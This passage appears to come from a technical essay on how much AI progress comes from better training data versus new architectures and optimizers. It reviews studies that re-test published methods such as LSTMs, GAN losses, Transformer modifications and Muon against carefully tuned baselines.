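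Larger models can supply data too. They can produce synthetic text by writing new documents or rephrasing old ones. They can also act as "teachers" in distillation, where a smaller "student" model copies, for example, the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token.

### The argument that most algorithmic progress is data progress

Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is progress in data. He notes that Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025, has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but performs far better. He attributes the improvement to Qwen3's training text, which is larger and much closer to what benchmarks test. Llama 2 was trained mostly on random web pages, and he suspects it would still do better on old forum posts and the history of spam.

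Developers also pay doctors, PhDs and other experts to write questions and worked answers. Beren estimates that Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply such data, each have revenue of around $1 billion. He now expects general AI somewhat later than he did before, because a system that needs this much prepared material seems to lack some core ability to learn.

He admits that his case is "theoretically just vibes". The comparison with Llama 2 also doesn't separate the effect of better text from that of more text. But an experiment supports his point about benchmarks. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a filter that keeps the web pages most similar to benchmark practice questions. On ten benchmarks, this gave a compute-equivalent gain of 4.7x over unfiltered text. The gain was 10.4x on a test of easy science questions but 1.8x on a test of working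 out what a pronoun refers to. On 39 other benchmarks, the model trained on those pages did slightly worse than one trained with Li and colleagues' filter, which didn't target the ten benchmarks directly.

Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, also expects better data to mainly improve models' benchmark scores and practical usefulness, not how well they predict text. That would reconcile Beren's claim with Gundlach and colleagues' ablations, which measured only prediction.

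### Swapping data and model recipes

Beren proposed training old and new architectures on old and new data, with the same compute, to see where the gains come from. In September 2026 two researchers published an experiment of this kind. They picked one open model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained a model with each of the 49 combinations.

The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 and differed in optimizer, normalization, position encoding and other components. The collections ranged from OpenWebText, made up of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to Ultra-FineWeb. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2025) built Ultra-FineWeb using a classifier, and they tested its examples of good text on a real model first.

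The experimenters couldn't compare losses fairly across different training texts, so they used ten relatively easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice. They measured gains at five compute budgets from $10^{17}$ to $10^{19}$ FLOP and looked for the best model size at each. The table shows the gains at the largest budget.

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain per year | Gain over six years |
|---|---|---|
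| Newer model recipe | 1.24x | 3.7x |
| Newer data | 1.51x | 12.0x |
| Both together | 1.57x | about 15x |

The amount of text can explain little of the 12x. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of $10^{19}$ FLOP uses about 6 billion tokens, and OpenWebText has about 9 billion.

The joint gain is much smaller than the 44x product of the separate gains. Even the upper end of its error range, 1.65x a year, compounds to only about 20x. Yet the experimenters describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent, because adding a fixed number of points for each recipe and each collection explained 88% of the variation in benchmark scores at about $3 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP.

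Score gains can add up in this way even if compute multipliers don't multiply. Suppose new data adds 6 points, a new recipe adds 3, and together they add 9, while cutting compute tenfold lowers the score by 6. A model with the new data can then match the old one on a tenth of the compute, a 10x gain. The new recipe offsets half of a tenfold cut on a logarithmic scale, a gain of about 3.2x.

If a second tenfold cut in compute also lowered the score by 6 points, the two improvements together would give 32x. If it lowered the score by 12 points, the 3 points left over after the first cut would offset only a quarter of the second, or 1.8x. The joint gain would then be 18x, even though the score gains added up exactly. The two multipliers can be multiplied together only if the score falls by the same number of points with each tenfold cut in compute.

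The real gap may have other causes. Each improvement might help less at small budgets, and the experimenters trained each of the 49 combinations only once. But the gap affects how much of the progress we should credit to the recipes. If both separate gains start from the 2019 recipe and data, six years of new recipes gave only about a 1.25x gain to someone who already had the 2025 data. Averaging over the two orders in which recipes and data can be improved, as Ho and colleagues did with Shapley values, attributes about 72% of the joint gain to data on a logarithmic scale.

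The experiment is also very small. Its largest compute budget is one thirty-thousandth of GPT-3's, and its passages are only 2,048 tokens long, so it can't detect recipe changes that help mainly with large models or long passages. The experimenters think model research was valuable mainly because it made larger amounts of compute usable. They tuned little besides the learning rate and did not test better tokenizers, expert-written answers or new ways to generate synthetic text.

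The results also depend on the choice of benchmarks. The Pile, a 2020 collection with many scientific papers, patents and computer programs, did worse than OpenWebText. The experimenters suspect that such text helps little with multiple-choice questions in everyday English. The Pile might have beaten OpenWebText on a programming test.

### Filtering when compute is plentiful

Filtering discards text, which becomes a problem when compute grows faster than the supply of text. Li and colleagues' filtered collection keeps 3.8 trillion of 240 trillion tokens. A developer who wanted to train on 100 trillion tokens would have to go through it about 26 times, and repetition helps much less after about four passes.

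*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) imitated this shortage by training models of several sizes on a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it, with as many passes as the compute budget allowed. For the smallest model, with 15 million parameters, most of the filtered versions worked better than the unfiltered sample. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did best on the unfiltered sample. These larger models even benefited from extra pages whose words were in random order, perhaps because such pages still show which words occur together.

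Mohri and colleagues predict that training on the full 240 trillion tokens will beat training on a standard filtered version at around $10^{30}$ FLOP. That is 2,000 times the compute used to train Grok 4, an increase that would take almost five years if training compute grew fivefold a year. Their largest sample had 10 billion tokens, so the forecast extrapolates to a dataset 24,000 times larger. They expect filtering to remain important wherever compute is scarce.

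The benefit of filtering lasted longer in experiments with plenty of fresh text. The benchmark-matching filter kept its advantage from $10^{19}$ to $10^{22}$ FLOP, though the best share of text to keep rose from the top 3% at $10^{20}$ FLOP to a projected 30% at $10^{23}$. Some dataset rankings do change with scale. Wang and colleagues report that FineWeb-Edu beat the less filtered FineWeb on a common-sense test after 8 billion tokens of training but lost to it after 380 billion.

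The advantage of data over recipes in the 49-way experiment may therefore be smaller for the largest models. Strict filtering should help less once compute outgrows the supply of good text, whereas the Transformer's gain over the LSTM grew with compute.

### The compute hidden in a teacher

Epoch AI considers synthetic text and distillation the strongest part of Beren's case, but how much compute they save depends on how many students share a teacher. DistilBERT used 3% of BERT's compute. If we include the teacher, a single student requires 103% of BERT's compute and performs slightly worse, so it saves nothing. If ten students share the teacher, each requires 13%, about an eightfold gain.

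*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a large set of experiments. Distillation beats ordinary pretraining if a teacher already exists or will train many students, but only up to a level of compute that rises with the student's size. If a developer needs only one student and has no teacher, it is better to train the student directly.

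Generating synthetic text also takes compute, which is easy to overlook. By Kaplan and colleagues' rule, a model uses two FLOP per parameter to produce each token. A model with 100 billion parameters would therefore use about $2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP to write a trillion tokens, two-thirds of the compute used to train GPT-3.

These costs matter less to a company that already runs a large model for its customers. But distillation mostly makes existing capabilities cheaper, so it is weak evidence of how fast the best systems improve. It also doesn't explain all of the measured software progress, since Ho and colleagues estimated their sixfold yearly rate after removing known distilled models.

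### Whether a filter is an input or an idea

Whether the sceptics are right about inputs can depend on whether we count better data as an input or an idea. Anson Ho's best guess of 10x software progress a year leaves compute with 41% of the credit. Suppose that data produced 72% of this software progress, as in the 49-way experiment. Inputs then get about 83% of the credit if better data counts as an input, and 41% if it counts as an idea. The 72% comes from tiny models without post-training, so neither total is a good estimate for commercial systems.

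A learned filter is hard to count as an input, because it adds no parameters or text, and running it takes little compute compared with a large training run. Expert-written answers fit that category better, because a developer can get twice as many by paying roughly twice as much.

Counting a filter as engineering weakens the claim about inputs but strengthens the comparison with ordinary tools. Li and colleagues had no theory predicting that Reddit explanations would make better examples than Wikipedia, so they tried both, much as an engineer might try several alloys.

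The filter could also count as an idea, that models learn more from text that explains things. That would count against the claim about inputs, though a sceptic could reply that knowing which books teach well differs from understanding how learning works. Someone who counts the filter as an idea could answer that training text shapes how a model reasons, so choosing it is an indirect way to design a mind. Experiments on filters give this answer little support so far, because they measure test scores and don't examine how the models reason.

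Filters also only partly support the sceptics' claim about compute-heavy trial and error. Researchers found them by trial and error, but many of the trials needed little compute. Li and colleagues' smallest test took 26 hours on one H100 chip, against 3,700 for a model with 7 billion parameters, and tests at the two sizes ranked ten filtering methods in much the same order (a correlation of 0.84). Wang and colleagues cut the compute needed to test a batch of text from 1,200 chip-hours to 110 by adding the text near the end of a model's training instead of training a new model from scratch. AI systems could run many such tests without a frontier-sized compute budget, although the reversal between FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu shows that small tests can lead to the wrong choice of text.

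## New architectures tested against well-tuned older ones

Most estimates of how much new methods contributed compare a new design with an older one. If the older design was poorly tuned, the comparison overstates the progress. Since 2015 several teams have re-tested published designs with more careful tuning or under identical conditions, and many of the reported gains shrank or disappeared.

### How a weak baseline creates a gain

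Suppose two image classifiers are equally good. With randomly chosen hyperparameters, each labels 70% of images correctly on average, and the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points. The inventor of the newer classifier tries 100 settings and reports the best result, which will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above average, or 75%. She runs the older classifier once, with its default settings. If the defaults suit her images no better than random settings, the older classifier scores about 70%, and her paper reports a five-point gain that comes entirely from tuning.

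| Settings tried for the older method | Its expected best score | Apparent gain of the newer method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 5.0 points |
| 10 | 73.1% | 1.9 points |
| 100 | 75.0% | None |

If each doubling of compute added one point, she would credit her method with a compute-equivalent gain of 32.

A new method can also look better because it has more parameters, more compute or a better starting point. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) found several unfair comparisons of this kind in metric learning, which trains a network to recognise when two images show the same kind of thing. One widely cited 2017 paper claimed huge gains, but its method started from the network ResNet-50, while the competing methods started from GoogLeNet. On a standard set of bird photographs, ResNet-50 scored 48.7% before any metric learning and GoogLeNet scored 41.1%.

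Most papers in the field also had no validation set, which is data kept aside for choosing settings. Researchers checked accuracy on the test images during training and reported the highest value they saw. That value partly reflects luck, because scores vary with random starting parameters and the order of training examples. Most papers reported no confidence intervals, although their improvements were often only a few points.

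### The LSTM and its rivals

By 2017, newer recurrent networks seemed to have overtaken the LSTM at predicting text. Researchers compared them by perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) re-tested the LSTM against two of the newer networks: the recurrent highway network, which does several processing steps per token, and NAS, which an automated search had found among thousands of candidates.

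Melis and colleagues gave all three designs the same number of parameters and used a program to tune the learning rate and a few other settings. Tuning one typical LSTM took about 1,500 trials. The table shows perplexities for networks with about 24 million parameters.

| Design | Earlier published result, Penn Treebank | Tuned, Penn Treebank | Tuned, WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 78.4 (in 2014) | 58.3 | 65.9 |
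| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 | 75.6 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 | 69.8 |

The LSTM, the oldest design, came first on both Penn Treebank and WikiText-2, and the three designs almost tied on a third collection of text. Retraining with different random seeds moved perplexity by roughly 0.4, and Melis and colleagues treat a gap of 1.0 as real, so luck is unlikely to explain the LSTM's lead. They suspect that the highway network improved less because its inventors had already tuned it more thoroughly. NAS fell further behind on WikiText-2, perhaps because the automated search had picked it for its performance on Penn Treebank, which would be the same mistake as choosing a method by its test score.

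Tuning doesn't explain the LSTM's whole 20-point improvement. The tuned network also used techniques published since 2014. One of them uses the same table of parameters for input and output words. Perplexity rose from 58.3 to 63.2 without it, and to 64.5 without a newer form of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. A statistical fit to published scores would count all 20 points as software progress, though they came from a mix of new ideas and better settings, not from a new architecture.

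In *LSTM: A Search Space Odyssey*, Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015) had already tested the LSTM's own design in a similar way, comparing the standard version with eight variants on speech, handwriting and Bach chorales. They tried 200 random hyperparameter settings for each design on each task, 5,400 runs in all, and no variant performed significantly better than the standard version. The learning rate alone accounted for more than two-thirds of the variation in test performance.

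Two of the variants did much worse on every task. One lacked the function that keeps the network's output within a fixed range, and the other lacked the forget gate, which lets the network discard old information. The original LSTM had no forget gate, so at least one later change improved the design. By 2015 the forget gate was part of the standard version and no longer counted as a new proposal. Six of the eight variants removed a component, so the results are better evidence about which parts an LSTM needs than about whether adding new ones would help.

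### Loss functions for images

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of one network that produces images and another that tries to tell them from real ones. After the first GAN appeared, researchers proposed many new loss functions for it. Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017), in *Are GANs Created Equal?*, tested seven losses with essentially the same networks, using 100 random settings for each loss on each of four image collections. They concluded that none was consistently better than the non-saturating loss from the original GAN paper. A supposedly worse loss could beat a better one if it was tuned more.

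Their best scores support a weaker conclusion. The scores measure how far the generated images were from real ones, so lower is better. One newer loss scored 30.0 on photographs of celebrities, compared with 55.0 for the older non-saturating loss, but 20.3 on handwritten digits, compared with 6.8. Another newer loss, WGAN, roughly tied with the older one on digits and did better on the other three collections. But settings that worked well for WGAN on one collection often worked less well on another, so someone with few trials might miss its advantage. The choice of loss made a large difference, but the best choice depended on the images and on how much compute went into tuning.

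In metric learning, Musgrave and colleagues re-tested 13 losses published between 2006 and 2019. They used the same network for every loss, tuned each loss's own settings without looking at the test images, and averaged ten training runs. On photographs of birds, the contrastive loss from 2006 came first, with 68.1%. The best newer loss beat it by 3.7 points on photographs of cars and 3.1 points on photographs of products for sale, whereas many papers had claimed to more than double its accuracy.

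Some of the low baseline scores seem to come from a single 2016 paper. Its program applied the contrastive loss, which learns from pairs of images, to only half as many pairs as there were images in a batch. A batch of 32 images contains 496 possible pairs, and the program would have used 16. Most later papers cited the poor results instead of running the older loss themselves.

Several of the newer losses came with theoretical arguments for why they should work better. Musgrave and colleagues point out that an explanation for a gain that doesn't exist must be wrong. I think this is better evidence for the sceptics than the accuracy figures, because it bears directly on whether researchers understood what they were doing. It comes from a fairly small field, though, and other advances may have had good theories even if these ones failed to predict which loss works best.

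### Changes to the Transformer

In most re-tests of Transformers, researchers held the settings fixed and changed one part of the network, instead of tuning every version. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, tried dozens of published changes on a model with 223 million parameters, and most did not help.

Some of the changes that helped were small, such as a different nonlinear function. Others added parameters or made the model slower. Most of the rest came from people who had worked in the codebase the team used for its tests, which suggests that some gains depend on details of the code. Mixture-of-experts designs were among the successes.

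Fixed settings can favor the baseline, whereas a weak baseline favors the new designs. Narang and colleagues took their settings from T5, a fairly ordinary Transformer, so the settings probably suited the baseline better than the more unusual designs. They tuned one of these, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Only two of 25 configurations beat their first attempt. The best lowered the loss from 2.40 to 2.265, still worse than the baseline's 2.182 after the same number of training steps. They accept that tuning might improve some results, but argue that a useful change should work without special settings, and that if settings were the main problem, more of the changes would have helped by luck. Still, tuning lowered the Universal Transformer's loss by 0.135, while the best new nonlinear function lowered the baseline's by 0.055 at the same stage, so fixed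 settings could easily have hidden a modest real improvement in another design.

In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 19 other changes. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 23 billion tokens each and averaged their scores on 12 benchmarks. They also trained the baseline with three random seeds to measure how much scores vary by chance, and got a standard deviation of about 0.2 points.

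Six changes looked better than the baseline by the usual statistical standard. If 19 useless changes each have a 5% chance of passing by luck, there is a 62% chance that at least one will pass. After a correction for this, only two of the six remained significant. Softpick, which sets small attention weights to exactly zero, gained 0.9 points, and HybridNorm, which moves some of the normalization, gained 0.7. At 3 billion parameters, HybridNorm failed to train with any of the three seeds, although it might have trained with different settings.

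The paper's title may be a little too pessimistic. Zhao and colleagues also trained Softpick and six other promising changes at 3 billion parameters, and all seven beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. They trained that baseline only once, so an unlucky baseline run could have made all seven changes look better than they are, but the gaps are several times the variation they measured at the smaller size. A threshold strict enough to exclude lucky results will also exclude small real gains, and the GPT-2 speed records show that many small gains can add up.

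Zhao and colleagues also found that models with similar losses can have very different abilities. Replacing the usual attention weights with a sigmoid function raised the loss by only 2.4% but lowered the average benchmark score by 16 points. Gundlach and colleagues measured only loss in their ablations, so they could have missed such differences.

### Convolutional networks and Vision Transformers

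Vision Transformers divide an image into patches and apply attention between them. From about 2020 they replaced convolutional networks at the top of the rankings for ImageNet, the image collection used in AlexNet's contest. But many comparisons used ResNet, an old convolutional network, and some also trained it with an old method.

Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021), in *ResNet strikes back*, kept the 2015 design of ResNet-50 and updated only the training, with newer optimizers and ways of altering the training images. The network then labelled 80.4% of ImageNet images correctly without extra data. If a researcher trains a new network this way and compares it with a ResNet trained by the 2015 recipe, the gains from six years of better training will look like gains from the new architecture.

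Improving the design of the convolutional network also helped. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (Liu, Mao et al., 2022) changed a ResNet step by step to resemble a Vision Transformer, using only standard convolutional components. The resulting network reached 87.8% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet and was competitive with Transformers. This counts against the idea that attention was essential. It also shows that architecture mattered, because several of the design changes helped close the gap.

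In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) tested the belief that convolutional networks fall behind Vision Transformers when data and compute are plentiful. They pretrained a convolutional family called NFNets on about 4 billion labelled images, tuned the learning rate for each training length and compared the results with published scores for Vision Transformers. Compute is measured in thousands of hours on one core of Google's TPU-v4 chip.

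| Network | Type | Pretraining compute | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | About 110 | 90.3% |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | About 120 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | About 130 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | About 280 | 90.45% |

Smith and colleagues say their result reinforces Sutton's bitter lesson, since compute and data seem to matter most once a model is "sensibly designed". The comparison is imperfect because the team estimated the Transformers' compute from training speeds, and NFNets run relatively well on this chip. Even so, a tie at this scale is good evidence that neither type is far ahead on ImageNet.

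This comparison is weaker evidence that design doesn't matter. Smith and colleagues define a sensible design as one that can represent complex enough functions and keeps the training signal stable from layer to layer. For years, researchers did not know how to keep that signal stable in very deep networks. NFNets date from 2021, so the comparison was between two modern designs.

### Cheaper replacements for attention

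Linear attention avoids the cost of comparing every pair of tokens by changing how the layer calculates its weights. The layer turns each token into three lists of $d$ numbers, called a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The output for token $i$ is then

$$\frac{\varphi(q_i)^\top \sum_{j \le i} \varphi(k_j)\, v_j^\top}{\varphi(q_i)^\top \sum_{j \le i} \varphi(k_j)}$$

where $\varphi$ is a fixed function. Neither sum involves the current query, so the layer can keep two running totals and update them with each new token. The totals contain $d^2 + d$ numbers, or 16,512 if $d$ is 128, however long the passage is. As *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) points out, this makes linear attention a kind of recurrent network. State-space models, such as Mamba, also carry a fixed-size memory from token to token.

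A fixed-size memory can't hold every detail of a long passage, so many developers build hybrid models that combine linear attention layers with some ordinary ones. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) compared 72 models trained for the study, with up to 1.3 billion parameters and six kinds of linear attention in different proportions. The proportion made little difference to how well the models predicted text, but models with more ordinary attention were better at recalling specific information, especially when they had fewer than three linear layers for each ordinary one. The linear designs that performed best on their own did not always perform best in hybrids.

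*Scaling Linear Attention with Sparse State Expansion* (2025) describes a design with a larger memory. The models it compares differ only in their attention mechanism. A hybrid with five linear attention layers for each ordinary attention layer performed about as well as a Transformer overall. Leaving convolutional layers out of every model may have handicapped rival designs that normally include them. The inventors also had an incentive to tune their own method harder than the others, so independent replication would be useful.

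The xLSTM is a redesigned LSTM. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) compares it with Transformers similar to Llama over 672 training runs and describes its performance as competitive. The result depends partly on passage length. With a fixed compute budget, a Transformer trains on fewer tokens when passages are longer because attention uses more of the compute, while an xLSTM can train on as many as before.

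In these tests, the newer designs' clearest advantage over Transformers is that they need less computation to process long passages, while ordinary attention is still better at recall. If recurrent designs stay competitive at commercial scale, attention was one of several good solutions. The Transformer would still be a real improvement over older LSTMs, but researchers might have achieved much of that improvement another way.

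### Advantages that a fair test can miss

Melis and colleagues published their results in July 2017, a month after the Transformer appeared. Their finding that a well-tuned LSTM could match newer designs does not extend to the Transformer, the most important architecture of the decade. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the Transformer kept its lead over the LSTM even though they tuned the learning rate separately for each. A more thorough search of the LSTM's settings might narrow that lead, but if it cut the compute the LSTM needs by the same factor at every scale, the lead would still grow with compute.

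A small test may not reveal an advantage that grows with compute. Suppose a new design ties with a well-tuned older one at $10^{17}$ FLOP, and its advantage then grows in proportion to $C^{0.39}$, the rate Gundlach and colleagues measured for the Transformer over the LSTM. At $10^{23}$ FLOP, the older design would need $10^{0.39 \times 6} \approx 220$ times as much compute to match the new one. More tuning trials at $10^{17}$ FLOP would only confirm the tie. To detect the difference, researchers have to tune both designs at several scales and compare how fast they improve.

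Most of the re-tests used only one or two model sizes. In Zhao and colleagues' results, the rankings changed considerably even between 1.2 and 3 billion parameters. Softpick fell from first place to sixth, and one combination of changes that was statistically indistinguishable from the baseline at the smaller size scored highest at the larger one. Some of this reshuffling is probably noise, because each model was run only once at 3 billion parameters.

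These studies make it likely that much of the progress claimed in individual papers came from tuning, which supports the sceptics' view of research as costly trial and error. They are much weaker evidence about where the field's total progress came from, because one success can outweigh many failures. If 39 of 40 proposed changes do nothing and the other cuts the compute needed tenfold, the field has still gained a factor of ten from an idea. Developers then build that change into the next baseline, as they did with the forget gate, so it no longer shows up as an improvement in later re-tests.

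## New optimizers tested against well-tuned AdamW

The optimizer is one of the easiest parts of a training recipe to replace, because a developer can swap it without changing the model or the data. Most developers of language models use AdamW. Researchers have proposed many replacements and claimed that several reach the same loss with half the training. Gains that large could account for a noticeable part of software progress, but the most careful re-tests found gains of about 10–40%.

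### How an optimizer changes a network

After each batch of text, the training program calculates a gradient for every parameter, which is how much the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. The optimizer decides how far to move each parameter in response. The simplest, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), moves it against its gradient:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, g_t$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the parameter's value at step $t$, $g_t$ is its gradient and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Researchers usually add momentum, which replaces $g_t$ with a running total of recent gradients so that random differences between batches partly cancel.

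SGD uses the same learning rate for every parameter, so a parameter whose gradients are 1,000 times smaller moves 1,000 times less. AdamW corrects for this by dividing by the typical size of each parameter's gradients:

$$\theta_{t+1} = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,\theta_t - \eta\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t} + \varepsilon}$$

The running average of the gradient is $m_t$, the running average of its square is $v_t$, and $\varepsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Two parameters with steady gradients of 0.001 and 1 now both move by about $\eta$ per step. Multiplying by $1 - \eta\lambda$, called weight decay, shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero. The original Adam, from 2014, had no separate weight decay.

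AdamW treats each parameter separately, while matrix-based optimizers such as Muon use the fact that a layer's parameters form a grid. Any update to the grid is a sum of patterns, each of which changes many parameters together, and a few patterns may be much stronger than the rest. Muon keeps the patterns but makes them about equally strong. Calculating this exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates it with a few rounds of matrix multiplication. *Navigating LLM Valley* (Ranganath, 2026) explains that there is no settled theory of why equalizing the patterns helps. Muon also stores one running average where AdamW stores two, which saves about 4 gigabytes per billion parameters. Developers still use AdamW for some of the network, including the table of numbers that represent each token.

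### Early challengers to Adam

Optimizer comparisons are especially vulnerable to weak baselines because an optimizer's settings affect its results so much. Choi and colleagues showed in 2019 that the way researchers tune optimizers largely determines which one performs best. Even the seemingly minor setting $\varepsilon$ can matter. If it is much larger than $\sqrt{v_t}$, the denominator of Adam's update hardly varies and Adam behaves like SGD with momentum. In *Descending through a Crowded Valley* (2021), Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig found that the best optimizer depended on the task and that unequal tuning could explain most of the claimed speedups.

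The optimizer LAMB was designed for large batches, which let developers spread each update over more chips. It rescales Adam's update separately for each layer. Its inventors used it to pretrain BERT, a 2018 language model, and claimed that Adam couldn't match LAMB once a batch contained more than 16,384 passages. In *A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check*, Nado, Shallue and colleagues (2021) tuned Adam for batches of 32,768. After the same number of updates, BERT scored 91.58 on a question-answering test when trained with Adam, against 91.48 with LAMB.

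Some of Adam's earlier deficit probably came from flaws in the BERT code. Its version of Adam lacked a standard correction for the first updates, and its learning rate jumped when it should have started to fall smoothly. More than 3,000 copies of the code on GitHub contain this second error. The case for LAMB also included a mathematical bound on how quickly it learns, but Nado and colleagues showed that Adam satisfies a similar bound.

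They also matched LARS, a related optimizer for images, with an old form of momentum. This took only a few changes to the LARS recipe, but finding them took a long series of experiments. They don't claim that the older optimizers are better, since more tuning might improve the results of either the older or the newer ones.

### Ten alternatives to AdamW

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison for language models. It tested AdamW and ten alternatives, most of which were claimed to be 1.4x to 2x faster.

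They found that many papers had copied AdamW's learning rate from the recipe for GPT-3. On a model with about 100 million parameters, tuning the learning rate alone made AdamW twice as fast, a gain as large as most of those claimed for new optimizers. Giving all optimizers the same settings would also be unfair, because the best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW but 0.6 for Lion, an optimizer discovered by a computer search.

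Wen and colleagues therefore tuned each optimizer separately, in three phases. First, for each of six combinations of model size and amount of text, they varied one hyperparameter at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change helped. Second, they identified the hyperparameters whose best values change with scale and re-tuned only those on six more combinations. Third, they fitted formulas to the results to predict good hyperparameters for a model with 1.2 billion parameters. Varying one hyperparameter at a time can miss changes that help only in combination, but this is far more tuning than most baselines receive.

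Wen and colleagues trained models with 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters on one to eight times the usual 20 tokens of text per parameter. They measured each speedup as a compute-equivalent gain, based on how much text AdamW would need to reach the new optimizer's final loss. This measure leaves out the extra arithmetic that the new optimizer requires in each update.

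| Optimizer | Earlier claim | Measured, up to 520 million parameters | Measured, 1.2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 2x | About 1.3x, at most 1.4x | About 1.1x |
| Soap (matrix-based) | 1.4x | About 1.3x, at most 1.4x | About 1.1x |
| MARS (reduces gradient noise) | 2x | Under 1.2x on average for this type | Not tested |
| Sophia (estimates curvature) | 2x | No significant gain | Not tested |

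Soap's inventors, who had tuned AdamW independently, made the most accurate claim. At 1.2 billion parameters, neither Muon nor Soap was significantly faster than NAdamW, a small 2016 modification of Adam. Muon averaged 66.98% on ten benchmarks, slightly below AdamW's 67.15%.

The results also depended on when losses were compared. An optimizer that is ahead halfway through training may finish behind, because loss curves can cross while the learning rate falls towards the end. Measuring losses partway through a run had also distorted Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law.

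The speedup's fall from 1.4x to 1.1x as models grew matters more for large models than any single speedup. The Transformer's gain over the LSTM, by contrast, grew with compute. Wen and colleagues extrapolate that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW on a 7-billion-parameter model trained with 20 tokens per parameter. A well-written matrix-based optimizer also needs up to 10% more compute per update, which could already cancel a 1.1x gain.

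The decline may not continue, for two reasons. First, the speedup of matrix-based optimizers grew with the number of training tokens per parameter, and developers now often use far more than 20. Second, for the largest model, the team checked its predicted settings with a full search only for AdamW. If the predictions were slightly worse for Muon, poorer tuning caused some of its decline. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) argues instead, as its title indicates, that matrix-based optimizers keep their advantage when researchers adjust the settings properly for model size.

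### Why two careful comparisons disagree

Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained about 2,900 models and got a different ranking. At 720 million parameters, AdEMAMix and MARS came first, ahead of Muon. AdEMAMix is AdamW with a second, slower running average of the gradient.

Wen and colleagues did not test AdEMAMix, so they directly disagree with Semenov and colleagues only about MARS and Muon. They attribute this disagreement mostly to batch size. Semenov and colleagues did their most extensive tuning on small models with batches of roughly 16,000 to 260,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. Smaller batches give noisier gradients, so methods that average out noise, such as MARS and AdEMAMix, help more when batches are small.

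The hardware influenced these choices. Wen and colleagues had 128 Google chips, and smaller batches would have left them partly idle. The other team seems to have used one to eight GPUs at a time. So which optimizer is better depends partly on how many chips a researcher has.

Batch size can't explain the result at 720 million parameters, where Semenov and colleagues used a million tokens per batch. Wen and colleagues suggest that tuning explains it. Semenov and colleagues used learning rates of 0.001 to 0.002, some carried over from smaller models, whereas Wen and colleagues found that 0.004 to 0.008 usually worked better at 520 million parameters. They also tuned a separate learning rate for the token table when they used Muon. Their explanation is plausible, but they are one side of the disagreement, and they call their investigation initial.

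The two teams agree that short tests exaggerate the advantage of new methods. In Semenov and colleagues' smallest models, many optimizers beat AdamW after one or two billion tokens, but as training continued, AdamW narrowed its gap to Soap and an improved Muon. Semenov's team also found that AdamW did worse in long runs when $v_t$ mostly reflected the last 20 updates, a setting many developers use, than when it reflected the last 1,000.

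### Evidence that some gains are real

Muon came out of the contest to train GPT-2 quickly, where a new idea has to beat a program that many people have already tuned. The Chinese company Moonshot AI later used a variant of Muon to train Kimi K2, a model far larger than 7 billion parameters. This shows that Muon works in a large commercial run, but Moonshot would have had to train the same model with AdamW to measure how much compute Muon saved. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues, 2026) cites *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) as a large-scale study with favorable results for Muon.

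AlgoPerf is a contest with stricter rules than most research papers follow. As *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) describes, entrants train several kinds of network to a target result as fast as possible on identical hardware. They must specify how they choose every setting, so they can't tune their own method more than the baseline. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025) reports that the two winning entries trained 28% and 8% faster than their respective baselines. Wen and colleagues say that matrix-based optimizers and methods that reduce noise did well, which agrees with their own findings. But five different entries were each fastest on at least one of the eight main tasks, so a developer can't assume that the overall winner will suit a particular network.

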